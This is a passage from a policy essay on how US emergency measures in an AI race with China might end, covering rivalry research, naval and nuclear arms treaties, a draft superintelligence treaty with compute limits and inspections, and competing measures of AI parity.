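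When Congress repealed the 1979 law, it kept three sections, listed in the U.S. Code's *Export Administration*, that impose sanctions on foreigners who break multilateral export controls or help to spread missiles or chemical and biological weapons. Congress directed presidents to carry out these sanctions under IEEPA, which requires a declared emergency. Trump's 2025 notice gives this as the reason the emergency "must continue".

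His explanation seems legally sound, and the fault lies mostly with Congress, which could pass a short bill giving the three sections their own authority. But in the notice issued each August, presidents still certify that the country faces an extraordinary threat "related to the expiration of the Export Administration Act of 1979", a law that Congress has since mostly repealed.

What remains of the emergency is small and probably does no great harm, since the government's main export-control powers now come from the 2018 law, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). It is still a discouraging precedent, because ending it never depended on Moscow or Beijing. Congress could have ended it in any year by passing a law, but the law it passed in 2018 left just enough in place for the emergency to continue.

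### How political scientists date the end of a rivalry

Political scientists have studied when and why hostile states stop being rivals. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz used a list of "militarized disputes" since 1816, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. They called a rivalry "enduring" if the same two states had at least six such disputes over at least twenty years. Of more than 1,100 pairings in their data, 63 qualified. Most of the others faded after one or two disputes. The few rivalries that don't fade early can last for decades, as the one between India and Pakistan has since 1947.

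In this method, a rivalry is over when at least ten years have passed without a dispute. The wait helps historians tell a real ending from a pause, but it would make a very poor trigger for repealing emergency measures. If two countries had their last confrontation in June 2030, their rivalry would not count as over until June 2040. A president who continued an emergency every August would have signed ten more notices by then. If two warships had a tense encounter in 2038, the wait would restart and last until at least 2048.

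In *Security, Bargaining, and the End of Interstate Rivalry* (1996), D. Scott Bennett counted a rivalry as over only if the states had stopped fighting and had also settled the issues between them or given up their claims. He added the second condition because states can stay hostile for years without threatening each other. His definition dates the end of a rivalry more precisely, often to the day of an agreement. But he too counted an agreement as the end only if the next ten years stayed quiet, so people living through those years could not yet know whether the rivalry was over. He found that rivals were more likely to settle when they faced a common threat from outside.

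Goertz and Diehl's best-known finding, from their 1995 article *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries*, is that at least one political shock occurred shortly before nearly all rivalries began and before the great majority ended. The shocks they looked for were world wars, large transfers of territory, sudden shifts in power, civil wars and newly independent states. They concluded that a shock is close to necessary for ending a rivalry but far from sufficient, since many rivalries survive several.

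The finding is a little weaker than it sounds, because a shock could count even if it came some years before the rivalry ended. The past two centuries had so many wars and upheavals that some shocks would have fallen within that period by chance. Still, the finding fits the end of the Cold War well. Shocks are public, which helps anyone waiting to see a measure repealed. But nobody can schedule one, and a shock may as easily start a new rivalry as end an old one.

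In *How Rivalries End* (2013), Karen Rasler, William Thompson and Sumit Ganguly studied 32 attempts to calm ten rivalries, including those between Egypt and Israel and between the two Koreas. In the successful attempts, a shock first made leaders doubt their old policy, and they came to see the other side as less threatening. One side then made a conciliatory move, the other responded in kind, and both kept it up. This process takes years and can fail at any step.

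The end of Egypt's rivalry with Israel led the government to lift its state of emergency, but it declared another when it faced a different enemy. The first emergency began during the war with Israel in June 1967. Egypt signed a peace treaty in March 1979, and President Sadat lifted the emergency in May 1980. After Islamist soldiers assassinated him in October 1981, the government declared a new emergency, which lasted until 2012.

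A rivalry can also restart. Thompson lists the rivalry between the United States and China as ending in 1972, when Nixon visited Beijing, and beginning again in 1996. Someone who asked in 1975 for the repeal of every measure against China would have been right that the rivalry had ended, but an official who refused because it might return would have been right about that too.

None of these scholars studied technology races. Their data would exclude the chip rivalry with Japan, because the two allies never threatened each other with force. An AI race could continue for decades without a military dispute, or end while ships still confronted each other near Taiwan. The research is a better guide to how long the hostility behind AI-race measures might last than to the course of the race itself.

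It also suggests that repeal sometimes comes before a rivalry ends and helps end it. Nixon lifted the American trade embargo on China in June 1971, eight months before his visit, while the two countries still had no diplomatic relations. The embargo dated from the Korean War, and lifting it was one of the conciliatory moves that made the visit possible. If he had waited for the rivalry to end first, he might have waited much longer. The same approach is riskier with advanced chips, because a president can restore an embargo if the other side doesn't respond, but can't take back the chips companies sold in the meantime.

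## Could a treaty end the emergency?

A treaty could end the emergency, and is probably the closest a race can come to an armistice. If the United States and China signed limits on AI, people would have a public date and a document that both governments had accepted. But the treaty would have to limit something inspectors can count, and Congress would have to pass a law repealing the emergency measures. So far the two governments have agreed to hold talks, to warn each other of AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

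### The case for a treaty

If an AI race has no natural endpoint, the countries in it have to create one. They can do this with a treaty, in which each side accepts a limit because the other does. The need to stay ahead is then no longer a reason to exceed that limit.

A treaty would also weaken a president's case for continuing an emergency. Trump's last two notices on rivals' technology rely on the "long-term strategies" of countries such as China. After a treaty, he would have to explain why a strategy that China had agreed to limit, under American inspection, was still an extraordinary threat. His opponents could quote the treaty he had signed, much as Justice Black quoted Truman. Both governments would also have to agree on the end date, whereas Washington alone would have judged when the war on al-Qaeda had reached Johnson's "tipping point".

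A treaty is better than an armistice in one respect, because negotiators of an AI treaty could list the restrictions each side must drop and set a deadline for dropping them, while cease-fire talks between generals don't usually cover matters such as investment law.

A treaty can end the emergency only if it sets a limit that both sides can measure and gives each a way to check the other. Cheating also has to take long enough for the honest side to notice and respond.

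### The battleship treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning more battleships than they could comfortably afford. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty American ships and naming the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty the following February. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers:

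| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total in capital ships and settled for 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had also been reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew how much they could concede.

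The treaty limited quality as well as numbers. No new capital ship could weigh more than 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, no signatory could start building one for ten years. The negotiators defined a ship's weight to exclude fuel and reserve water for the boilers. They provided for no inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, and each country expected its naval attachés and spies to notice one.

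The treaty worked rather well for battleships, and the United States didn't start another until 1937. But the rivalry moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a country could have, so navies began building cruisers of the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a total, mostly because the Americans and the British disagreed. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930, eight years after the first treaty.

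An AI treaty could leave the same kind of gap. If it capped the size of new models, the two countries could compete in robotics or by running more copies of the models they already had.

The Washington treaty was to last until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan, which now wanted equality, gave notice on December 29, 1934, and the treaty ended at the end of 1936. In November 1937 the Japanese navy began building the *Yamato*, which weighed almost twice the old limit, behind screens. Foreign navies didn't learn its true size for years. Even so, it took four years to finish, and by then the United States had ten new battleships finished or under construction.

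### What happened when New START expired

A more recent treaty, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. The two countries stopped inspections during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed them. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but said Russia would respect the limits.

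The treaty allowed one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so it expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but no formal agreement followed. On the day the treaty expired, he wrote that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead of extending the old one. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

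Binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals were thus replaced by a conditional promise, on a date everyone had known for five years. If Congress had repealed emergency measures because of such a treaty, it would have had to decide whether they would return when the treaty ended. If they returned automatically, the treaty would only have suspended the emergency. If they did not, cautious legislators might refuse to link repeal to a treaty at all. A reasonable compromise would be to require a new vote to restore the measures, so that officials would have to argue for them again.

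### Writing the repeal into law

Congress has tied an arms-race measure to a treaty before. In February 1929 it authorized fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier, and let the president suspend construction if the United States signed a further agreement on naval limits. But the law left that decision to the president. A stronger version for AI would end the investment controls ninety days after a named treaty takes effect, whether or not the president still wants them.

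Emergency measures that a treaty is meant to end should probably expire when it enters into force, not when it is signed. The Washington Naval Treaty took effect eighteen months after signing, once all five countries had ratified it. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, has never taken effect, because 44 named countries have to ratify it first and several haven't, including the United States and China. A badly drafted AI treaty could delay the repeal of emergency measures just as long.

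American sanctions on Iran are an example of emergency measures that ended because of an international agreement. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to cut back its nuclear program before it got relief. International inspectors confirmed on January 16, 2016 that it had done so, and President Obama revoked four sanctions orders the same day. But he couldn't repeal the sanctions that Congress had written into law, so he had to waive them for a few months at a time. That March, he also renewed the national emergency behind the orders. President Trump left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, and he didn't need to declare a new emergency to bring the sanctions back.

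Removing the investment controls on China completely would require a president to end the emergency and Congress to repeal or amend the COINS Act.

A formal treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Overriding a veto takes the same share of senators, but with a treaty the president would be seeking their votes instead of opposing the measure.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

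Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, so they want to stop its development until people know how to build it safely. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country.

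The draft limits the amount of computation that developers can use to train an AI system, counted in arithmetic operations:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers have to hand over their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site have to approve the training in writing.
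- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

Anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would also update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the owners had described it truthfully.

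The draft also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. This is its most drastic part, but without it the limits on computation wouldn't last long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. Battleship designers couldn't do anything comparable, because no improvement in design would let a 350-ton ship match a 35,000-ton one.

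The treaty would have unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The researchers expect that the halt could last for decades. They leave the exact conditions for ending it open, but suggest that governments could lift it once the field had a long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse.

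This treaty would remove much of the reason for AI-race measures. Chip sales between members would get a "presumption of approval", so the United States could hardly keep refusing to sell China its best AI chips. The treaty's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve sales of chip-making machines, so the United States could still block those. None of the fifteen articles deals with investment, so Congress would have to decide separately what happens to the investment controls.

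Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. An administration that has promised to sustain American dominance in AI would have to abandon that policy to sign this treaty. The plan is also very different from the naval treaty, in which countries mostly gave up ships they would have struggled to pay for.

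### Would inspectors have enough warning?

Inspectors can't measure an AI system's abilities the way they can measure a missile's weight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can predict with confidence what a system will be able to do before it is trained.

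A government's warning time depends on how many chips the other side can hide and how far past the limit the danger begins. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table extends their figure to larger hidden clusters, assuming the chips work together equally well at every cluster size. It also includes their view of how easily governments could find these clusters.

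| Hidden computing power (in H100s) | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perhaps quite poor | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 4 months |

If the danger begins around 10²⁷ operations, intelligence agencies have about three years to find 10,000 hidden chips, which is nearly as long as the battleship *Yamato* took to build. They have only a day if it begins just above the legal limit. Better training methods would shorten the longer times too. After four years of progress at the estimated rate, a cheat could reach the same capability in about two weeks instead of three years.

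The figure of 10,000 chips is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, takes its own figure of 10,000 H100s from a single analysis, which showed that outsiders can detect a site of this size but didn't establish the smallest site they could detect. The survey also leaves out how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, and it gives little attention to countries that hide their chips. Those are probably the most important questions for a treaty between two rivals.

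*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that governments could begin visiting data centers now, using nuclear inspections as a model, but that visits take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of checking combines short-notice visits, tests that destroy sample chips, and constant monitoring for deception. The study quotes an earlier assessment that this is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

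That doesn't rule out a treaty. The Washington treaty had no inspectors, and its members could live with some cheating because one illegal battleship wouldn't decide a war. If a single violation of an AI treaty wouldn't be decisive either, imperfect checks may be good enough. But officials who believe that the first country to reach a certain level of AI will dominate the others forever can't tolerate even one successful violation. So the people who most want emergency measures because of the race may also be the hardest to satisfy with a treaty.

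### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments' teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks aren't necessarily about systems smarter than humans.

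The two governments described the deal slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one as promising it "in November 2026". The Chinese announcement also called it an "AI Dialogue", although Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had said both sides agreed to use Trump's term. Such differences hardly matter for a conversation, but treaty negotiators would have to agree on what they were limiting.

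In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the United States had established the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, does not mention any session of the dialogue. Neither government seems to have announced one by the end of the month, though Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19.

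Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding both as covering "any military decisions" and as meaning that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. An AI system that picks targets for a single drone might break the first rule but not the second. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) is broader and vaguer. It reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

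| Agreement | What it commits the two countries to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September 2026) | Exchanging views on AI | Any limit on developing or using AI |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Having a way to warn each other | Which incidents count and what notice each side owes |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | Keeping humans involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

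None of these is a treaty, and none limits how capable either country's AI can become. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he argued that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The understanding can't serve as an endpoint for the AI-race measures, because the official who announced it also restated the reason for those measures.

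The American restrictions have grown during the talks. The Treasury proposed its broader investment ban four weeks after the September summit, and the new licensing rule for data centers took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts interviewed by CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs to test the improvement in relations.

Still, modest agreements can come before serious ones. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty that starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels, before the United States and China begin telling each other about large training runs. By that scheme, the two countries are somewhere in the first two of six stages, and actual limits come in the third.

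### Would enforcement become the new emergency?

To police a strict AI treaty, governments would need powers that most people would find exceptional in peacetime. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers, track where former researchers work, and place auditors inside some organizations. Governments would have to punish people who did forbidden research, and the ban would also cover teaching or publishing it. If a country kept breaking the rules, others could sabotage its data centers or, as a last resort, bomb them.

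These powers go well beyond the current AI-race measures, which mainly burden investors and exporters. They would also have no expiry date. A national emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it, whereas this treaty would continue until the Executive Council agreed to change it. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force for both.

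Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a superintelligence it could control might give unrivaled power to one to ten people. That argument depends on their prediction about superintelligence being right. They also note that the American government already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This shows that a democracy can tolerate such powers, but it doesn't show that the powers would end, since those nuclear restrictions date from 1946 and are still in force.

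A better defense of treaties is that inspection powers would be agreed, bounded and reciprocal. The Senate would debate a published text before the powers took effect, while a president can continue an emergency with a two-sentence explanation. The draft allows at most twenty surprise inspections a year in each country, and the inspected country has to approve the inspectors. Reciprocity also gives governments a reason for restraint, because American negotiators who asked for the right to search any Chinese laboratory would have to let Chinese inspectors search American ones.

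Inspection powers can also end on time. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range missiles and allowed inspections for thirteen years. Inspectors watched the gates of a former missile factory in each country and could examine vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The inspections stopped in 2001, as planned, but the ban continued until the United States withdrew in 2019.

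This reply is convincing about what governments may do to each other, but less so about what they may do to their own citizens. An American researcher whose employment the government monitors gains little if China monitors its researchers too. Both governments might be happy to monitor their own scientists, in which case reciprocity wouldn't restrain them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which proposes ways to police such bans, warns that its methods "could be misappropriated toward harmful ends".

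The AI-race measures could also continue under the treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks developed to enforce American export controls could later help monitor an international agreement. Reusing them would be efficient, but officials could then keep the same inspectors and chip records under a new justification, as they kept export controls after the Soviet Union collapsed. The study rates on-site inspection as one of the strongest methods available, but also one of the most invasive. Comparing a company's declared use of its chips with its line of business isn't invasive, but it provides only weak evidence.

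A narrow treaty would need less policing. If the two countries only counted chips in large data centers, inspectors would have no reason to interview researchers. But the race could continue in algorithms and robots, as the naval race continued in cruisers, and a president would have grounds to keep the emergency. A treaty broad enough to remove those grounds would require the most surveillance. Anyone who wants a treaty to restore ordinary freedoms therefore has to decide how much of the race it needs to stop.

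## Could verified parity end the emergency?

Verified parity probably would not end the emergency by itself. Parity here means rough equality of capability between rivals, verified by a method both accept. If the United States and China were about equal in AI and both knew it, neither could expect to dominate the other, and officials could no longer defend exceptional measures as a way to prevent domination. But the two countries are close by some measures and far apart by others, and nobody has decided which ones count. There is also reason to think rivals compete harder, or even fight, when they are nearly level.

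Parity is attractive because labs in both countries could keep working, and the governments would only have to agree on how to compare them. But because the labs keep working, two countries that are equal in June may not be equal in December.

### Essential equivalence in the Cold War

The United States has accepted parity with a rival before. In 1972 it signed an interim agreement with the Soviet Union, known as SALT I, that froze the number of missile launchers on each side. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 on land and the United States had 1,054. The agreement left out bombers, of which the Americans had more, and it didn't limit warheads, though the Americans had begun putting several on a single missile. Senator Henry Jackson still thought the totals made the United States look inferior, and Congress asked the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any future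 treaty. In 1974, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers.

James Schlesinger, the defense secretary at the time, called the American aim "essential equivalence". Harold Brown, who held the job under President Carter, said this meant that the Soviet Union must not be able to coerce anyone with its forces, and that American advantages had to offset Soviet ones. For example, Soviet missiles could lift more weight, while the United States had more warheads. Officials therefore had to judge equivalence across the two whole arsenals, and they used the counts to support that judgment.

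The counts also depended on what each side could see. A satellite could photograph a silo but not the warheads inside the missile. The negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, agreed in 1979 that once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. The Soviet Union agreed to count some single-warhead missiles in Ukraine this way because their silos resembled nearby silos for missiles with several warheads. New START, the treaty that expired in February 2026, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although some can carry more than a dozen. Both governments accepted these rules even though the resulting counts were partly fictional.

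Even so, a president could deny that parity existed. The Senate never approved SALT II, and in March 1982 President Reagan said that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority". The allies kept their technology embargo on the Soviet bloc throughout the period of parity. Truman's emergency over communist imperialism ended during that period, in 1978, but only because Congress had decided to end old emergencies in general. Parity helped the two countries limit their weapons, but American officials don't seem to have treated it as a reason to repeal any measures at home.

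### How far behind is China?

Analysts cannot photograph AI capabilities as they can missile silos, so they mostly compare test scores. Many comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the best of these are Chinese and most leading American models are closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached its score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the model for download on November 4, 2026, and 93 days on December 3. It grew by one day each day, although neither model had changed, because this method counts the time since the closed model reached that score. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

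Kimi looked better still on another index from the same testing firm. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 when it first became available in October, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to a defense ministry than a general score does. In October, the research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind across a range of tests.

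Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, which may explain the difference. Comparisons can also rely on outdated models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* dates one instance of near-parity to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a composite scale and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. But GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, because the company had already released o1.

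The two countries are far from parity in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its electrical power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which Huawei chips would fill the buildings. They estimated its computing capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so the share could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 percent even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exactly right.

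The national estimates, which cover more than two sites, are lopsided too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. The writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), and Kahl's figures from 2025 implied five to one.

### Which number would trigger repeal?

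Suppose Congress had written a law that ended the investment controls once China reached parity. The table applies four possible definitions to these figures.

| Definition of parity | Did China meet it? |
|---|---|
| Its best model scores at least 90% as high as the best American one | Yes on one index in October (95%) and on another in December (92%) |
| Its best open-weight model is no more than 90 days behind | Yes until November 30, no since December 1 |
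| Its best open-weight model is no more than six months behind in cybersecurity | Probably not in October, by a few weeks at most |
| It has at least half as much computing power for AI | No, about a seventh or a ninth |

Under the second definition, parity would have ended without either country doing anything. A model with 90 percent of another's score may not be able to do 90 percent of its work, so the first definition is less simple than it looks.

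Parrack gives a good reason to prefer the fourth. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China, in its companies or its armed forces. The models also might not stay equal. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. But a spy who copied a model could produce parity overnight, and the public might never hear of it.

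Even in computing power, whether China appears to be catching up depends on the measure. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Officials could cite the first forecast to argue that China was catching up, or the second to argue the opposite. Comparing electricity would give a different result again, since Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, count it as China's strong point.

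Somebody would have to choose the test for parity. CAISI is the obvious American candidate, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept its verdict. American officials who wanted to keep the controls could always find a test on which China trailed. Chinese labs would want to show parity and might train their models to do well on whichever test the law named. A joint panel could keep its questions secret from both sides, but it would need access to unreleased models, which are among the things each country most wants to hide.

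The governments could copy Brown and weigh different advantages against each other, such as American chips against Chinese electricity and factories. This is probably the most sensible way to compare two countries, but it makes a poor trigger for repeal because it returns the decision to the officials whose measures are in question.

### Why level rivals may race harder

In a well-known economic model of innovation, equal rivals often step up their efforts, whereas the case for parity assumes that they calm down. Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers set out the model in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001). Two companies improve their technology one step at a time, and the one behind has to catch up before it can overtake.

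Suppose a company earns 10 when it is a step ahead of its rival and nothing when it is a step behind. Two level companies undercut each other's prices and earn only 1 each. A follower that catches up gains 1, while a level company that pulls ahead gains 9. Level companies therefore have much more reason than followers to spend on research, and they do so to escape competing as equals.

The result changes if the two companies quietly share the market when they are level and earn 5 each. Catching up and pulling ahead are then both worth 5, so drawing level no longer makes them try harder. Aghion and three colleagues tested this in a laboratory in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018). When they reduced what level players earned, those players invested more in research, and players who were behind invested less.

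Whether parity ended the emergency would depend on how safe each government felt with it. Two countries might tolerate parity if they trusted their measurements and expected to notice in time if the other moved ahead. If each thought the other could pull away within months, each would have the most to gain from pushing ahead when they were level. Verification could therefore calm a race by making parity easier to accept, but certifying parity once wouldn't do that.

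Hörner's model of an open-ended race is some evidence on the other side, since level companies in it generally don't compete hardest. A company in that model can build a lead of many steps, whereas in the simplest versions of Aghion's model, the follower copies old technology so easily that nobody gets more than one step ahead. AI models look more like Aghion's case, since followers have copied new methods within months, while chips look more like Hörner's. Neither economic model was built for countries, which care about survival as well as profit.

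### Is near-equality dangerous?

According to the power-transition theory that the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, a dominant country keeps the peace while it is much stronger than all others, and war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. An official who believed this could argue that a country most needs its emergency powers at parity.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output since 1860 as their measure of power. They counted two countries as equal once the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger's output. Among the strongest powers, they found ten cases in which one country was overtaking another, and war followed in five. They found no wars in the ten cases without overtaking, even though some involved countries that were about equal. Their evidence suggests that overtaking is more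 dangerous than equality. Stable parity might be fairly safe, but a measurement on a single day can't show whether parity is stable or one country is overtaking the other.

Twenty cases are very few, and the two world wars supply several of them. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino argued in *Lost in Transition* (2009) that power transitions are rare and more often result from great wars than cause them. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war. Defenders of the theory reply that the Americans were satisfied with the world Britain had made, but it is hard to measure satisfaction independently of whether the countries fought. Adjusted for prices, China's output passed America's about a decade ago, but it is still well behind at market exchange rates, so it isn't clear whether the dangerous moment has come.

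According to balance-of-power theory, an older tradition, equality keeps the peace because neither side can expect to win. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps explain when each view might be right. Countries may fight because they misjudge each other's strength, and verified parity would reduce that risk. They may also fight because one expects to be weaker later and can't trust the other's promises about what it will do then. Better measurement doesn't remove that distrust, and could make it worse by showing a government exactly how fast it is falling behind.

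### Peace through sabotage

Another kind of balance would rest on the threat of sabotage and wouldn't require equal capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that each superpower can already sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

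The argument for deterrence is that a country would feel threatened if its rival were about to build a superintelligence, whether or not the rival could control it. The country would therefore try to stop the project, first by spying, then by secretly corrupting the model's training, then by openly attacking the data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort with missiles. Since each side expects this, neither should try for dominance. A country that was a year behind could still deter the leader, so the two sides would not have to agree on a test score to establish parity.

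Verified parity might remove the best excuse for AI-race measures, the fear that a rival will win everything at once. But maintaining the balance takes a lot of work. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to collect information on the rival's AI scientists and prepare more cyberattacks. They also want sellers of advanced chips to obtain licenses that record each buyer, and more inspectors to check where the chips are. The chip rules are meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, so they would still have a purpose if the United States and China stopped racing. A government that knows foreign agents are trying to recruit its AI researchers will probably also watch those researchers more closely.

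The nuclear comparison is also inexact. A country that launches its missiles can expect to be destroyed in return, while a country whose training run fails can repair the damage and try again. Deterrence also works best when each side knows what the other can do, but a government that reveals a cyberattack in advance helps its rival block it. Both sides would have to keep finding new ways into each other's systems, without being sure those would work.

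Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". They hope that growing wealth will improve relations, after which several countries could slowly develop superintelligence under joint supervision, but they set no date or test for this. Mutual assured destruction has lasted since the 1960s, and crews still staff American missiles around the clock. If AI deterrence works in the same way, the emergency about losing a race would give way to standing powers to spy, sabotage and track chips, and governments would take a long peace as proof that those powers were working.

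### When parity counts as losing

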